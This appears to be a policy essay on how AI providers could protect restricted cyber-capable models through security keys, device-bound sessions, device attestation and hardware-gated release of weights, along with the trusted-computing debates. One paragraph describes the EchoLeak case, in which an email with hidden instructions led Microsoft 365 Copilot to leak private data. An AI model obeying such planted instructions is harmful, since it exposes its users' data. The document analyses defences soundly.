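The price of a key would not stop a criminal group, since OpenAI's discounted pair costs $68, according to Axios. Identities are harder to replace, because each account needs a person who can pass the identity check, and the seller has to find another person if OpenAI closes the account for misuse. The modest position therefore requires both a key and an identity check. If only a key were required, a banned user could buy another one, while an identity check alone would let the seller find one willing person and sell that person's password to buyers around the world.

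### The evidence on account takeover

Google's 2019 study remains the best-known evidence that security keys work in practice. Google, which sells its own security key, spent a year working with researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego, to study attempts to hijack accounts. According to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*, the study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts, 1.2 million users and 14 kinds of login challenge, the extra checks Google makes when a sign-in looks suspicious.

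Almost every sign-in challenge stopped automated bots, but some were much better than others at stopping phishing. A code sent by text message helped to block 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. A prompt on the user's phone did better, at 99 and 90 per cent. Questions such as where the user last signed in blocked as little as 10 per cent of phishing, because a phisher can put the same question on a fake page. Google found no victims of targeted phishing among people who signed in only with security keys.

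Some of the attackers who targeted specific users were "hack for hire" groups, which charged about $750 to break into an account and sometimes kept trying for more than a month. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk. An approved cybersecurity account seems likely to attract such attackers, so the result is more relevant here than its age suggests.

Google's finding of zero successful attacks on people who used only security keys is weaker evidence than it looks. The company's summary omits how many such people there were and how often anyone attacked them, and people who used only keys by 2019 were probably more careful than most. But FIDO2's design gives good reason to expect very few attacks to succeed, which makes the result easier to believe.

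More recent figures mostly describe multi-factor authentication in general. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which draws on data from July 2024 to June 2025, reports that multi-factor authentication can block over 99 per cent of attacks on people's identities. This is weak evidence for security keys in particular, because most of the attacks were ones that almost any second factor stops, including a text message. In a summary of Microsoft's data from early 2025, the security company SOCRadar reports that more than 97 per cent were attempts to guess passwords. The remaining 3 per cent include attacks that a security key should be better at stopping, such as fake pages that relay a sign-in, but also the theft of sessions, which a key does not prevent.

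Those percentages count attempts, however, and a guess takes the attacker almost no effort. Someone who wants this researcher's account in particular will not give up after trying a list of common passwords. For her, the more useful number is the 24 per cent of targeted attacks that text-message codes failed to block in Google's study. The online summary of Microsoft's next annual report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, still counts phishing-resistant sign-in and passkeys among "the best safeguards" (Microsoft, 2026).

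None of these figures comes from an AI company's restricted programme. When OpenAI announced Advanced Account Security, it did not say how many members had lost accounts to thieves, so outsiders have no baseline for judging the rule.

### Sessions stolen after sign-in

A thief can skip the sign-in by stealing the researcher's cookie. After she signs in with her key, the website gives her browser this string of characters, which the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone else who has the string can act as her. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe malware that copies cookies from infected computers, and criminals who bundle and sell the access. They say that no operating system can reliably prevent this copying with software alone. Forrester raised the same objection to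 OpenAI's rule, saying that the protection is vulnerable to session theft unless every request requires a tap on the key.

OpenAI's precautions limit the damage. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, emails users when someone signs in, and lets them view and end active sessions. But using a copied cookie may not trigger an email, because it doesn't require a new sign-in, and even a short session may be long enough to get a working exploit from a model.

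A better answer is to tie the session to the computer as well. Ackerman and colleagues work on a method called Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google designed with Microsoft as an open web standard. When the researcher signs in, Chrome has her laptop's protected hardware create a key pair for that session, and the website stores the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies. To get a new one, Chrome must prove it still has the private key. A thief who copies the current cookie to his own machine can use it until it expires, but he cannot renew it.

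The provider does not have to approve her laptop for this. The browser makes a different key for each session and sends the site no device identifiers or attestation data, so she can still use any computer with suitable hardware and a browser that supports the method.

Support for Device Bound Session Credentials was spreading during 2026 but was far from universal. On May 28, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was generally available in Chrome on Windows, and that Workspace customers and personal account holders would get it without changing any settings. In August, TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* described support for only a subset of users on Windows and macOS. Helme's *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026)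 reported that by late September Windows had full support and the Mac version was still being released in stages.

Each website also has to add support for device-bound sessions. Helme founded Report URI, a web-security service that he believes was among the first outside Google to use them on a live site. His team deployed its first version on May 7, offered it to 1 per cent of logins in late July, and extended it to every login on September 1. Three weeks later, 67.7 per cent of active sessions were tied to a device, without users having to do anything. Helme warns that his customers are overwhelmingly security professionals and developers, whose browsers are not typical, but they closely resemble the people a cybersecurity programme would serve. OpenAI's description of Advanced Account Security does not mention device-bound sessions.

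Ackerman and colleagues report that Google has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" in the sessions it protects this way, but they give no number. But according to Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, if the security chip is busy or the renewal fails, Chrome falls back on an ordinary long-lived cookie where the site has issued one. A provider guarding dangerous capabilities could decline to issue one, though some honest users would then have to sign in again when their hardware had problems. Malware that works through the researcher's own browser remains a problem, because that browser can use the private key.

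The method also covers only browsers. A script that uses an API key has no session to bind, and Forrester points out that requiring a tap for every request would defeat the purpose of automation. The nearest equivalent for programs is short-lived credentials, which Anthropic now recommends.

### Lent keys

A researcher can lend a colleague her key and PIN, or sign in on the colleague's computer and take the key with her. Device-bound sessions do not prevent either, because the session is bound to the colleague's computer.

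Supporters of the modest position can say that lending on this scale is a much smaller problem than a password posted in a chat group. A researcher who lends her key has to meet the borrower, mail it to him, or help him sign in. The account also remains in her name, so if he uses it to attack somebody, OpenAI has a verified person to question and ban. That should deter a researcher who values her access, but it will not deter someone who applied in order to pass the account on, and OpenAI cannot tell the two apart by the key.

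### Lost keys

Strict sign-in rules work only if account recovery is strict too. An attacker who can phone the support desk, impersonate a researcher and have her key removed from the account doesn't need to defeat the key. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) notes that attackers commonly trick support workers this way and calls it "a good call" to leave recovery to the users.

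The drawback is that OpenAI's staff cannot let the real owner in without the key either. In one experiment in Google's 2019 study, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when Google challenged them, and 34 per cent could not recall their secondary email address. Google gave the risk of lockout as a reason for not challenging every sign-in. These figures overstate the problem for Daybreak, whose members know that they will need the key. One of the two keys in OpenAI's bundle is also small enough to leave in a laptop, though anyone who steals the laptop would then have the key too.

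The recovery keys OpenAI issues at setup are the fallback, but a burglar might find them in the user's desk. Each key works only once, and if the user thinks someone has seen them, she can replace the whole set, which cancels the old ones. The 48-hour wait delays honest users, but it also delays the burglar and may give the user time to act.

Forrester would prefer passkeys that stay on one device but need no separate hardware, combined with a synchronisation service and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. Its objections to hardware keys include the cost of replacing lost ones and the difficulty people with limited dexterity or vision may have using them. Synchronisation would make lockouts rarer, but it would do so by putting the passkey in more than one place, which the hardware requirement was meant to prevent. Forrester's approach may well be better for an everyday ChatGPT account.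 The hardware requirement is easier to defend for an account that relaxes safeguards on attack code, because a locked-out researcher can still use ordinary models while she sorts out her access, whereas a thief who gets in may harm people who never had an account.

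## The case for requiring managed or attested machines

A security key protects the researcher's sign-in, but it gives the provider no information about the laptop she works on. The key will produce a valid signature even if the laptop is carrying malware or is months behind on security updates. When the model can write working exploits, there is a good argument for checking the computer as well as the login.

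Malone, in *After Mythos*, expects hardware keys to push attackers away from copying credentials and towards hijacking sessions and abusing live machines. His company, Smallstep, sells a system for issuing certificates to company devices. If he is right, once every approved user has a hardware key, a thief who wants the exploit-writing model will have to get onto an approved user's computer, and the thief's chances will depend on how well that computer is managed.

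Computers may also be getting easier to break into. According to Malone, Anthropic's Mythos model spent about a month in testing and found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists had studied for decades. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. As attackers get similar tools, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack shrinks. This makes a laptop that is three weeks behind on updates a bigger risk, which a security key does not reduce.

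The model's answers also need protection once they are saved. Suppose the researcher's firm has Red approval, and she saves a working exploit alongside her notes on a client's network. Anyone who copies that folder has the exploit without needing her account, her key or her session. The provider can close her account but cannot delete the file from her disk. If her employer manages the laptop, it can require disk encryption, watch for malware, and wipe the machine if she loses it. A signed start-up record would make the management software's reports easier to believe.

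### From Google's offices to a US standard

Many companies used to treat their office network as safe. Anyone connected to it, including an intruder, could reach a broad range of internal systems. According to Duo's *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, Google cited the Aurora attacks, a series of intrusions it disclosed in 2010, as one reason for moving to a different design, called BeyondCorp. Google says BeyondCorp began as an internal effort to let every employee work from untrusted networks without a VPN, an encrypted link into the company's own network. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* states that the network a person connects from must not determine which services she can use, and that access depends on "what we know about you and your device".

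Others were moving the same way. John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for the general idea, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later set it out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as safe. NIST wants the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects. In its scheme, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator opens or shuts the connection accordingly, and an enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic.

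NIST states that a user's credentials are not enough to authenticate the machine she is using, and that an organisation may treat a machine differently, or refuse it access, if an attacker has subverted it, if it has known flaws, or if the organisation does not manage it. NIST's later draft guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), lists the device's health alongside the user's identity and the sensitivity of what she wants to reach, and calls for continuous reassessment after access begins.

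The standard is awkward to apply to AI customers because NIST wrote its principles for work inside an organisation or with its partners. NIST says that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers or the general public, with a partial exception for outsiders who have a special relationship to the organisation, such as registered customers. A penetration-testing firm that has passed OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetting seems to fit this exception much better than an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber does. The standard therefore leaves room for device rules on approved customers but doesn't recommend them.

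### How a service keeps unhealthy devices out

In *BeyondCorp*, Google engineers Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) describe the company's working system. It starts with an inventory, because a company cannot admit only its own laptops unless it knows which ones they are. Each device gets a certificate that serves as its lasting identity, but the certificate alone does not grant access. If it appears on a second machine, the system detects that other identifiers, such as serial numbers, no longer match, and lowers its trust in both machines.

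The inventory then collects facts about each device, including its operating system version, installed software, latest security scan result, and assigned employee. Google drew these facts from more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. A program called the Trust Inferer uses them to determine the highest access tier each device qualifies for. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security updates, and records that agree with one another.

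Each internal service has a minimum tier. When an employee tries to open one, a gateway passes her request to a central engine, which compares the service's minimum with her laptop's current tier, checks her credentials, and grants or denies access. Google calculates the tiers in advance, so a change in a laptop's condition usually reaches the gateways in less than a second.

A device that falls out of compliance may keep some of its access. In examples from Osborn and colleagues, a laptop missing a few non-critical updates drops to a middle tier and can still open some business applications. If it lacks a critical update, or its antivirus software reports an infection, it may be able to reach only the services that will repair it. A lost or stolen laptop can reach nothing. If a laptop stops reporting, the system evaluates it again, so malware cannot preserve the laptop's access by disabling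 the management software. Google could also block devices before they requested access, as it did with those that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a set of flaws in Android.

A model provider could grade access in the same way. If the researcher put off an important update for a week, she might lose the exploit-writing model but keep the ordinary one, then regain full access after installing the update and restarting. That is gentler than OpenAI's treatment of individual Daybreak members who remove their last hardware key.

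The provider would not need to see her employer's inventory, either. Malone favours certificates that last an hour over ones that last ninety days, with a fresh hardware check before each is issued. The employer's management service would renew the certificate only while the laptop passed its checks, and the provider would accept only current certificates. A laptop that failed at noon would lose access by one o'clock. But if the employer's software missed malware on the laptop, the service would keep renewing the laptop's certificate.

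Errors in Google's inventory also locked out people with legitimate devices. Purchasing staff mistyped serial numbers, and repair staff moved parts between laptops, so a single record could describe two machines. As Google added exceptions to its rules, employees found it harder to learn why the system had refused them, so the company built a separate tool to trace each decision and suggest a fix. An AI company would get similar complaints from customers whose inventories it had never seen. Osborn and colleagues described how they built the system but didn't measure how many break-ins it stopped, so their account is better evidence that a large company can run device rules than that the rules keep attackers out.

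### Programs with nobody at the keyboard

Much of the demand for capable models comes from software. A server may scan a company's code overnight, or an AI agent may work through a list of suspected flaws, with nobody there to touch a security key. NIST counts both people and non-human requesters, such as applications, among the "subjects" that a system should check. For an AI provider, the non-human requesters may be the more important group.

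A long-lived API key lets people bypass a requirement to use managed, attested machines. Suppose a provider requires a researcher to sign in from such a machine, but then lets her create an API key that works for a year. If she pastes the key into a script on a server, anyone who reads the script can then use the model from any computer. Replacing the key every seven days would still give a thief up to a week of access.

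Such thefts happen on a large scale because many companies use the same software components. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites a compromised Python software package, with 97 million downloads a month, that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. They used the tokens to take large volumes of data, which they searched for more credentials. The attackers could use the tokens without an employee's laptop, so even a perfect laptop policy at the affected companies would not have stopped them.

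Workload identity, which Anthropic recommends to its cybersecurity customers, replaces the stored key with a short-lived credential that the program obtains when it runs. The platform running the program, usually a cloud service, issues it a signed token that identifies the program. The program sends this token to the AI provider, which checks the platform's signature, confirms that the customer has registered the program, and returns the credential.

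The platform confirms only the program's name, though, not what the program does. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the usual arrangement in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. A program presents its service account, and a broker releases the secrets that the policy allows for that account. The broker relies on Kubernetes' management layer to assign accounts properly, so an intruder who controls that layer can give a program an account it shouldn't have.

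Attestation can close this gap on cloud machines that have a trusted execution environment. The AI provider issues a credential only if the signed measurement matches software that the customer registered. If an intruder swaps in another program, the measurement changes and the provider does not issue the credential.

Software attestation is in one way easier on servers than on laptops. A customer builds a server image once and runs hundreds of identical copies, so one set of correct values works for all of them. The researcher's laptop accumulates browser extensions, half-finished tools and updates in no fixed order. A provider that wanted to require attested software could sensibly start with machines that run unattended.

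Material written by other people can still mislead an attested agent. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant leak private data to an outside server, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The attack didn't alter Copilot's software, so measurements of the software before and after would have been identical.

### Releasing a model only to approved hardware

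The strictest form of device control applies to the model itself. Some customers want to run a closed model on their own servers, often to keep sensitive records in-house or inside their country's borders. To do so they need the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without the provider's knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against publishing the weights of the most capable models because nobody can revoke or update them after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A provider that gives weights to a single customer faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since a contract cannot retrieve a copy.

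In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard still in developer preview. Under the standard, a model's weights stay encrypted until the customer's server proves that it meets agreed conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

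In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explained the decision to release a model's decryption key. The process starts with a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software allowed to use them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign the manifest. When the customer's server starts up, it requests a single-use challenge from this service. The server's processor, and its graphics chip if the policy requires it, then sign evidence that covers the challenge, a measurement of the running software, and a public key the server has just created for this exchange.

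The key service checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, confirms that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked the hardware's credentials, and looks for the measurement in the manifest. It uses a copy of the manifest that it already trusts, because a customer could otherwise write and sign a more lenient one. If any check fails, the service releases nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the server's new private key can read it. A customer who passed off another machine's evidence as his own would therefore receive a model key he could not use.

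The server must also renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving the model and erase the key. A provider could use this to withdraw a model after discovering that the customer had misused it, which is the power Amodei says is missing from open weights. The provider could also build its safety filters into the approved serving software. If a customer removed them, the software's measurement would change, and the server would not get the key the next time it started.

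The public demonstration tests only some of these intentions. Pogorelec explains that it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's signature and a placeholder in place of a real key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 accompanying tests also passed, but they check the standard's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. OPAQUE says that it separately carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A builder relying on the exchange would still have to test the machines it planned to use.

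Siddique also acknowledges that if the approved software can export the weights, it can do so on attested hardware too. The scheme depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, and physical attacks have sometimes exposed such keys. It controls which server can run the model but not who can query it, so an intruder on the customer's network could send requests to a properly attested server. The customer would therefore still need rules about people and laptops.

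Interest in this kind of control extends beyond OPAQUE. In a post on Microsoft's security blog, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Lahiri (2026) argues that organisations need new ways to verify systems and software before releasing data, credentials or models to them.

### Matching the check to the risk

The plausible version of this position requires stricter checks for access that could do more harm, since few people would want the full set for a chatbot that helps with homework. Two reports from 2026 set out such tiers in some detail.

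Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and input from 39 experts. The paper is about outside evaluators, who test closed models for dangerous abilities and sometimes need to see the models' inner workings. Its access–risk matrix rates each combination of a type of access, from sending prompts to changing the weights, and a risk, such as model theft, the bypassing of safeguards or stolen credentials. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps the attack, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

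In the matrix, model theft is a medium risk when someone can only send prompts, because an attacker can train an imitation on the answers, and a high risk when someone can read the weights. Stolen credentials are a medium risk for prompt access and a high risk for access to the computers that run the model. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they rest more on expert judgement than on counts of incidents. They still support the general point that stolen credentials, and access that continues after it is needed, make other threats worse at every level.

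They recommend different controls for different risks. Against stolen credentials, they list security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, and a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. Against theft of the weights, they list trusted execution environments and workspaces from which nobody can export anything. Such a workspace would also help protect the researcher's saved exploit, because if she had to do the most dangerous work on a machine the provider hosted, her own laptop would hold much less worth stealing.

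*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), covers AI tools that predict or design proteins, genomes and the like. A few of these tools could help someone make a dangerous pathogen more harmful. The report sorts the tools into four levels of risk and sets a condition of access for each. The condition is usually one step lighter for people who use a tool over the internet than for those who download it, because the host can watch for suspicious requests but cannot oversee the use of a downloaded copy.

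| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | As above, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | As above, with a specific project that needs it | As above, with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello's low level includes a broad model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has tested in the laboratory. Their high level includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new experiments confirming how variants behave. To verify users, a host might start with an institutional email address, then require a video call or a government identity document, and for the riskiest tools ask to see grant papers and speak to a colleague who knows the project.

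All of these checks concern the person and the work. Carter and Butchello set no condition for the computer a virologist uses to open the results, even at the high level, though they suggest hosting some models on protected infrastructure that prevents downloading. Hurel and colleagues go somewhat further with security keys and security assessments, but they don't call for software attestation on evaluators' laptops.

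Few proposals would make full device attestation a condition of using dangerous AI capabilities. Malone wants companies to attest their devices to protect their own systems, but he doesn't suggest that AI providers require it of customers. OPAQUE's standard covers the server rather than the customer's device. Anthropic requires controlled or managed devices for its upper tiers, but takes the customer's word that they are used. The full position has to be assembled from these related ideas. The closest thing to a trial of it is Google's experience with its own employees, over whom it had far more authority than any provider has over its customers.

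### Declaration, audit and proof

One objection to Anthropic's approach is that nobody checks the devices. A firm that wants Red Team Access declares that its staff use devices it controls. If firms make this declaration falsely, the rule excludes only those that admit they don't have such devices.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lying. Google had every reason to keep accurate records of its own laptops and still got some wrong. A customer's security officer could declare in good faith that the firm manages every laptop and be wrong about a dozen. The threat of losing a contract deters lying, but it won't stop an officer who believes the statement is true.

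An audit catches some of these mistakes. The auditor can ask for the list of laptops, pick thirty, check whether their disks are encrypted, and compare the list with the payroll to find people who have no laptop on it. She can also check whether the firm carries out its background checks. But she sees only a sample, over a limited period, so a laptop that somebody takes out of management the week after her visit may go unnoticed for a year. Even so, an independent check is much better than a bare promise. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, requires one to back up its members' yearly declarations.

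Cryptographic proof has nearly the opposite strengths. It can cover every laptop at every sign-in, and an administrator cannot produce it by mistake. But it covers only what the hardware can measure, so a signed start-up record contains nothing about the researcher's background check or about whether she copies her results to an unmanaged computer with a USB stick.

Proof is better evidence than an audit for a claim about a laptop's condition, while an audit is better for a claim about how a firm treats its staff. A declaration is useful as a first step because it commits the customer to a specific control that the provider can later ask it to prove. Google tightened its rules in stages. It first wrote a policy that matched its existing practice, then tested its planned restrictions against records of real traffic to see what would break, and only then raised the requirements. An AI provider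 could likewise collect device certificates for a few months without refusing anybody, to find out how many of its customers' declarations were true.

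## The case against making access depend on devices

Google tried out its device rules on its own staff, but an AI provider would apply them to other people's computers. People have argued about that difference since 2002. The early critics objected to the control that attestation gives outsiders over a person's machine. Device rules for AI models also face two newer objections: that anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model, and that a provider would learn more from a user's requests than from their computer.

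### The trusted computing dispute

In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD backed a plan to build security hardware into PCs, which they called trusted computing. The TPM comes from this plan. Microsoft was also working on software called Palladium that would use the new hardware.

Seth Schoen wrote *Trusted Computing* (2003) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. He thought much of the plan was useful, and welcomed hardware that would stop one program from reading another's memory, hide keystrokes from spyware, and lock files to the program that created them. But he objected to the design of remote attestation, which sometimes treated the computer's owner as "just another attacker or adversary".

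Schoen observed that a website could not reliably tell what software a visitor was running, so it could not force her to use the software it preferred. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers got in with other browsers by setting them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers, people got in the same way. With attestation, a site would receive a signed, accurate report of the visitor's software and could refuse anyone using a browser it did not accept. It might do this for reasons unrelated to security, such as making sure that visitors saw its advertisements.

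Ross Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, worried more about software companies. When people told him that PC security was surely a good thing, he asked, "security for whom?" He argued that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running. One of his examples was a law firm that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office. In 2003 it could install a rival product, train its staff and convert its files. Under trusted computing, once it held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would need signed permission from each of them before it could move the files.

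In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman called the plan "treacherous computing". He contrasted it with GPG, an encryption program from his own free-software project, which lets anyone who decrypts a file copy, forward or print it. He argued that GPG gives its users a security feature, while the new hardware would impose restrictions on them.

The plan's supporters answered that attestation was voluntary and that owners could switch the chip off. Anderson replied that the chip would then withhold the keys to their files, and that by 2008 switching it off might be "simply intolerable". Schoen answered at more length in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), a response to a draft policy from Intel. He pointed out that people who decline to attest can end up worse off because others accept. Once most of a bank's customers can attest, it becomes practical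 for the bank to refuse the rest. He drew a comparison with the secret ballot, which protects voters from bribes and threats by leaving them unable to prove how they voted. In his view, PC owners had the same protection as long as they could not prove what software they were running.

These predictions have a mixed record. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" for enforcing copy protection and said the chips in PCs were not dangerous. By 2022 he had changed his mind. The newer TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation, and Google's attestation service for Android phones was already keeping people from running some banking apps on GrapheneOS, an alternative version of Android. Anderson's date was wrong for PCs, but the kind of exclusion Schoen described did happen on phones.

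These arguments are weak against OpenAI's rule for individuals, which lets the researcher run any software she likes on her laptop. The control objection applies to rules that would require her laptop to report its software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a rule yet.

### Owner Override

Schoen also proposed Owner Override, a way to keep most of the benefits. An early sketch appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), after the plan's developers had asked their critics how to redesign it. An owner physically present at the machine could make it sign a description she chose instead of the true one. Malware could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes she did not know about, while she could keep her deliberate changes private.

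The drawback of Schoen's override is that nobody could use attestation to check up on an owner they distrusted. Schoen accepted that this would rule out using it to catch cheats in online games. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he reported that the companies had so far resisted the idea. A 2003 article from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, compared the override with keeping attestation accurate and regulating its misuse. The article noted that a company might easily hide an anti-competitive motive behind a security justification, but reached no conclusion about which remedy was better.

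An AI provider could still get some use from attestation with an override. The honest researcher has no reason to conceal malware on her own laptop, so the provider would still learn about some infections. If the provider had registered her laptop's key and the override changed only the software description, a thief could make his own laptop report any software he liked but could not pass it off as hers. The override would mainly protect a customer who wanted to deceive the provider about her own machine.

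Schoen made an exception for company computers, because the company owns them and can decide what its staff run when they use its systems. Anthropic's rule for its upper tiers fits this exception quite well, since the customer's firm controls the laptops and Anthropic accepts the firm's declaration that it does. If Anthropic asked for the signed start-up records instead, the firm would have to answer to an outsider about computers it owns, which is the situation Schoen objected to. A declaration is weak evidence, but it gives the provider less power over the customer's computers.

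### Google's plan for the web

In May 2023, Google engineers proposed adding attestation to web browsers. Under their plan, Web Environment Integrity, a website could ask the browser for a signed token in which a trusted party, usually the maker of the operating system, vouched for the visitor's device and software. Wiser (2023) explained in *Intent to Prototype* that the aim was to fight fraud, such as bots buying up concert tickets. Google also hoped that sites would stop identifying visitors by collecting details of their browsers, a practice that allows widespread tracking.

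A developer with a modified phone soon objected that the feature could lock legitimate users out of parts of the web. Wiser said he shared the concern and offered a possible remedy called a holdback, in which some eligible devices would send no token. If one in ten visits from ordinary phones came without a token, a shop would have a strong reason not to refuse such visits, because it would turn away a tenth of its good customers. But Wiser also recognized that bots could hide among the held-back visitors, and anti-fraud companies had already told Google that a holdback would make the feature less useful to them.

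Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, asked what would happen to anyone who wanted to build a browser from source code. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged his former colleagues to withdraw the proposal, saying it turned the customer into an adversary. EFF's *WEI?* warned that sites would block people without an "approved" system, and Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* listed the browser makers Mozilla and Brave among the critics. On November 2, 2023, Wiser announced that Google was dropping the proposal and would experiment only with a narrower feature for WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps.

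A Microsoft engineer pointed out in the same discussion that Apple had already shipped a similar feature. Apple's version met much less resistance, partly because websites need visitors and few could turn away everyone without an Apple device. An AI company running a restricted programme does not face that constraint. Anthropic already limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and it would lose little by refusing a customer with an unusual laptop. Commercial pressure would therefore do little to keep its device rules reasonable.

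### GrapheneOS and the list of approved systems

In May 2026, GrapheneOS accused Google and Apple of using attestation to shut out competitors. It said that Google's Play Integrity service rejects GrapheneOS "despite it being far more secure than anything they permit", while accepting phones that have had no security patches for ten years. On recent phones, the claim about missing patches can apply only to the service's lower grades, since the strong grade requires an update within the past year. The comparison is still awkward for Google, because many apps don't require the strong grade. Google and Apple had not publicly responded when Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) appeared on May 10.

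GrapheneOS asks app developers to accept its operating system without weakening their cryptography. Its compatibility guide explains how to recognise the system through Android's own hardware attestation, by adding the project's signing keys to the list they accept. According to GrapheneOS, Google could do the same but refuses because the project doesn't license Google's package of apps and services. The project also opposes a rival scheme from several European companies, which it expects to lock people out in the same way. It thinks services should not ban people's choice of hardware or operating system in the first place.

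This gives a model provider a fairly easy way to answer part of the complaint. If it ever checks phones, it could write its own list of accepted operating systems and include any that meets a published security standard, whoever makes it. Somebody would have to maintain the list, though, and it still wouldn't include the system of the researcher who compiles her own.

### Do narrow rules stay narrow?

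The best reply to all these critics is that they were defending general-purpose computers and the open web, whereas Red Team Access is a small programme that people choose to join. A researcher whose laptop fails the check can still read the news, bank online and work with ordinary AI models. She could also keep a separate computer for the restricted work and run whatever software she liked on her own laptop.

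Schoen's point about opting in still partly applies here. If most penetration testers get a model that writes exploits, clients may come to expect the speed it allows, and a tester who stays out because she objects to the device rules could lose work because of her competitors' decisions. But this affects only one profession, and losing some contracts is less serious than being unable to reach one's bank.

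The reply also assumes that the rule will stay limited to its original use, and the record on phones is discouraging. kevincox.ca's *Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) observed that Android's attestation checks were most common in Google Pay and banking apps, but Netflix, Snapchat, Pokémon Go and McDonald's used them too. A participant in the Google discussion complained that the McDonald's app, which they used mainly as a loyalty card, would not open on a modified phone. Once Google has built the check into phones, an app maker can add it at little cost, and it excludes too few people to hurt sales. Governments have adopted such checks as well. The European age-verification project that Tsai covered relies on Google's and Apple's services.

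On April 23, 2026, Google announced a product that can prompt website visitors suspected of being bots to scan a code with a smartphone, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to pass. GrapheneOS sees this as a way to bring attestation to Windows and Linux, because the person at the computer must own an approved phone. Google describes the check as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. GrapheneOS acknowledges that its users can currently pass. The check could lead to a wider requirement, but it isn't one yet.

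The rules have spread less elsewhere. Public opposition stopped Web Environment Integrity, and by 2015 the TPM had not become the copy-protection tool its critics feared. In AI, OpenAI tightened its sign-in rules for individual Daybreak members during 2026 but has not extended the hardware-key requirement to ordinary ChatGPT users, though this is less than a year of evidence. The phone example suggests that a provider should say in advance which capabilities justify a device check, because a check that is easy to add to one product will be easy to add to the next.

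### Open-weight models a few months behind

Someone whom OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model and run it without an account or a security key, and no one can switch off that copy later. If the open-weight model can do what the restricted one does, OpenAI's check does little except inconvenience honest researchers.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures open models' lag behind closed ones in general ability, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It takes an open model's overall score, finds the earliest closed model that scored as well, and counts the months between them. The lag was almost ten months in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026.

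Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that on October 16, 2026, the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

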